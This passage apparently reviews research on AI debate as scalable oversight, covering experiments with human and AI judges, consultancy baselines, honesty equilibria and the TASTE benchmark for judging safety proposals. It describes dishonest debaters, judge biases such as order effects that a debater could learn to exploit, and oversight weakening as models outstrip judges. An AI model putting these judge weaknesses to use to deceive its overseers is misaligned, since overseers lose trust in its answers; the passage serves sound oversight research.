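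Chen and colleagues also prove that competition alone does not guarantee improvement. In their model, debaters care only about the verdict and face no penalty for what they say. There is then always what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information about the truth and the judge can do no better than ignore the debate.

The proof assumes that a liar can send anything an honest debater could send, with the same effect on the judge. It therefore doesn't apply when the judge can check something, such as a certified quotation or a program's output, but it does apply when the judge understands none of the final claims.

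### People who start with the wrong belief

Some judges already hold a mistaken belief about the subject of the debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and only one side in 448 consultancies, where the side it argued was correct about half the time.

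| | Before and after a debate | Before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Both groups became more accurate after debates, so judge hacking did not show up on average. But the debaters were not optimized to exploit the judges. They also had reference documents to cite, so some of the gain may come from the evidence they gave the judges.

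People were also better calibrated after debates. Their Brier score, which measures error in stated probabilities, was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancies.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* built judges' starting beliefs into its experimental design. Its 100 questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, and each false answer fitted a broader misconception. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will readily believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with research on them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns of at most 100 words.

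People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (92 people), and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy (80 people). With only 92 people, the 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The study is good evidence that a debate can move people away from a misconception, but much weaker evidence that people judge reliably afterward.

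Filtering verdicts by confidence helped somewhat. Across the single-judge debates and those that preceded a group discussion, 61 percent of verdicts were right. Verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. Majority voting reached 62.5 percent accuracy and confidence-weighted voting 65.3 percent, while letting people discuss the debate added nothing. The small gain from voting is a reason for caution about relying on panels, which work well only if each member is already fairly accurate.

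### AI judges on the same questions

The same study collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. Without planted beliefs, debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, and significantly lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was not quite significant. The accuracy of three other commercial models barely changed.

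The contrast with people in the study's title is complicated by differences in starting accuracy. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, while people started at 41 percent. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time has little room to improve through a debate and much more room to get worse. Gemma's result is more worrying because Gemma was much weaker than the debaters, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address, and the debate eliminated the accuracy it had beforehand.

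To imitate misconceptions, the researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. When the belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because a model told to believe something may not behave like a person who believes it.

Rahman and colleagues got a different ranking. After reading debates, their AI judges were right 69.8 percent of the time by default and 78.5 percent when prompted to imitate particular participants, compared with 70.1 percent for people. Whether people or models judge better seems to depend heavily on the topic and the model.

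Running seven copies of one model as a panel of judges doesn't give developers independent errors. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5 percent of the time, while a judge in the minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of several different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent.

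### What a single adviser is worth

A consultant who is wrong half of the time is a weak baseline, but the figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough correction. People ended up right in 84 percent of sessions with a consultant who defended the truth and 37 percent with one who defended a falsehood. If a consultant is right a share x of the time and people react the same way, their accuracy is

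0.37 + 0.47x.

This exceeds debate's 70.1 percent once x rises above about 0.7. With a consultant who is right 90 percent of the time, people would reach about 79 percent. Consultancy may therefore be better than debate for someone who only wants a good answer from a model that is usually right.

A further baseline is simply believing the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right on exactly three of every four questions.

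People were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had copied its answers. They also moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong, though by about half as much as when it was right.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight. That comparison was not planned. Their stated probabilities were worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, the opposite of what Rahman and colleagues found for debate.

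A judge who accepts every answer the model gives is right 75 percent of the time in this experiment, but rewards wrong answers exactly as much as right ones. Copying the model is therefore a fair baseline for someone using it, but a useless one for someone training it. Recchia and colleagues mention a proposal by Sudhir and others to measure how strongly a protocol favours truth-telling over deception, instead of comparing the protocol with consultancy. Evaluating the claim that honesty is an equilibrium requires some measure of this kind.

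### Testing whether honesty wins more as debaters improve

Let h be the share of debates that the honest side wins against a dishonest opponent of equal skill. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the honest side averages 2h − 1 and the dishonest side averages 1 − 2h. A single measurement of h shows whether honesty is the better strategy at the debaters' current skill level. If the equilibrium argument is right, h should stay above one half, and ideally rise, as both debaters get better at winning.

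A study can find that debate helps judges and still contradict this. Suppose judges are right 50 percent of the time without a debate, 70 percent with weak debaters and 60 percent with strong ones. Debate beats the baseline in both cases, but accuracy falls as the debaters get stronger, which suggests that further training would eventually favour lying.

To test the trend, an experiment must hold the judge and the questions fixed while improving the debaters, and it must train the liar as hard as the honest side. The liar's training is easy to neglect. Developers train commercial models to be truthful, so these models may be unusually bad at lying, which would make the estimate of h too high. The study of people's misconceptions had to tell its debaters to stick to one line of argument, because they might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words.

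In the hidden-story experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but those debaters could show the judge certified quotations. There is less evidence on judges that are simply less capable than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and others that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model, but success fell in every game as the model became stronger relative to its overseer.

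For a model that proposes answers, the corresponding measure is the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. In the programming and puzzle experiments, the critic raised this difference by about 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings. This increased incentive to be right supports debate as a training signal better than the rise in macro-F1 does, but the experiments don't show whether the incentive would persist under training against the same judge.

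### Judging research instead of exam questions

All of these experiments used short debates about single questions, with known answers so that the judges could be scored. The intended uses are different. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model's safety research is sound, which no test suite or answer key can settle.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher rated one proposal at least two points higher out of five and was strongly confident in that preference. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, chose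 the researcher's preferred proposal in 60 percent of the pairs, and almost all the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. A debater could learn to exploit either bias.

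The labels are also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussion and filtering. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. In a debate over a typical pair of these proposals, there might be no agreed right answer for an honest debater to defend.

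At these error rates, a protocol like FBS debate would need many more debates. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, it needs 40,000 debates when the judge errs 20 percent of the time. That would rise to about 54,000 at 23 percent, the researchers' error rate, and to about 530,000 at 40 percent, Fable 5's. The final claims of a debate should be simpler to judge than whole proposals, which would reduce the number of debates needed. But the calculation assumes random errors, and the models' errors were partly systematic.

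*TASTE* tested judges without debaters. Adding a debate about each pair would bring the experiments much closer to the intended use. But with only 92 pairs, a debate would have to improve accuracy by roughly 15 to 20 points for the effect to be reliably detectable.
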